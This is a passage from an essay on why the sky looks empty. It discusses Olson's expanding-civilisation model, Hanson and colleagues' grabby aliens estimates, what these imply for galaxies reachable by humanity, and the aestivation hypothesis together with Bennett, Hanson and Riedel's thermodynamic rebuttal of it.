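The calculation also assumes that we would see expanders if they existed. Olson models them as bubbles that appear at random and grow until they fill the universe. Probes form the leading edge, and visible engineering follows after a delay. If the probes travel at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light that could reveal them.

Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away sends out probes at 99 percent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the probes would reach us only about ten million years after the light from their departure. If they travelled at half the speed of light, astronomers would have a billion years to notice them. A silent sky is therefore good evidence against slow expanders in our part of the universe, but weak evidence against very fast ones.

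Hanson and three co-authors use this effect in the "grabby aliens" model. Grabby civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Hanson and colleagues wanted to explain why humans exist so early. If life has to get through n hard steps, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation grows as

chance ∝ (time available)ⁿ

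Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate for n. A planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as another would be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so nearly all civilisations ought to appear in the distant future. They answer that grabby civilisations will soon have filled the universe, so anyone who sees an empty sky has to arrive early.

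They estimate the model's three unknowns from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, the date at which humans appeared, and the fact that no alien region is visible. The results are startling:

- Grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe.
- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- We could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

On these numbers, humanity's descendants would get at most about a thousandth of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. Delay would also lose us more galaxies than he calculated, because rivals would take the ones we left. But in a race lasting at least 200 million years, starting a year late would lose only about one part in 100 million.

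The model depends heavily on the claim that humans are early. If planets around small stars are unsuitable for advanced life, our earliness is much less puzzling. Hanson and colleagues reply that the puzzle remains unless almost all such planets are unsuitable, and that life could develop in many ways, for example on worlds covered by oceans. Yet in their own calculation with six hard steps, if no planet stays habitable for longer than ten billion years, humans may be no earlier than the first tenth of civilisations, which would be mildly surprising at most.

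The model also doesn't show that humans will expand. It allows a civilisation up to ten million years to become grabby, so it would fit the facts equally well if uploading proved impossible for the next million years. If even one quiet civilisation has ever existed elsewhere in our galaxy, Hanson and colleagues estimate that fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become grabby. Humans would presumably face the same odds.

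### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest instead that the sky may be quiet because old civilisations have already expanded and are now dormant. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Its background radiation is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will reach a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

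Even if this were right, it would favor early expansion, because the sleepers would have to seize their resources before going to sleep and guard them. They would also want to stop stars from burning fuel that they could use later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković therefore predict that we should see much less of this waste, but the stars we see seem to be shining normally.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the physics. The hypothesis assumes that a computer has to dump its heat into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of hot objects next to cold ones, and an engine between them can power the erasing of bits and put the heat into the colder object until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the difference between the two objects, not on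 the background radiation, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

A civilisation would have a reason to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel also show that the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to take that matter. With a little material, even cold, inert rock, it can build a large insulated box, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and later run an engine on the temperature difference between the box and whatever else it owns.
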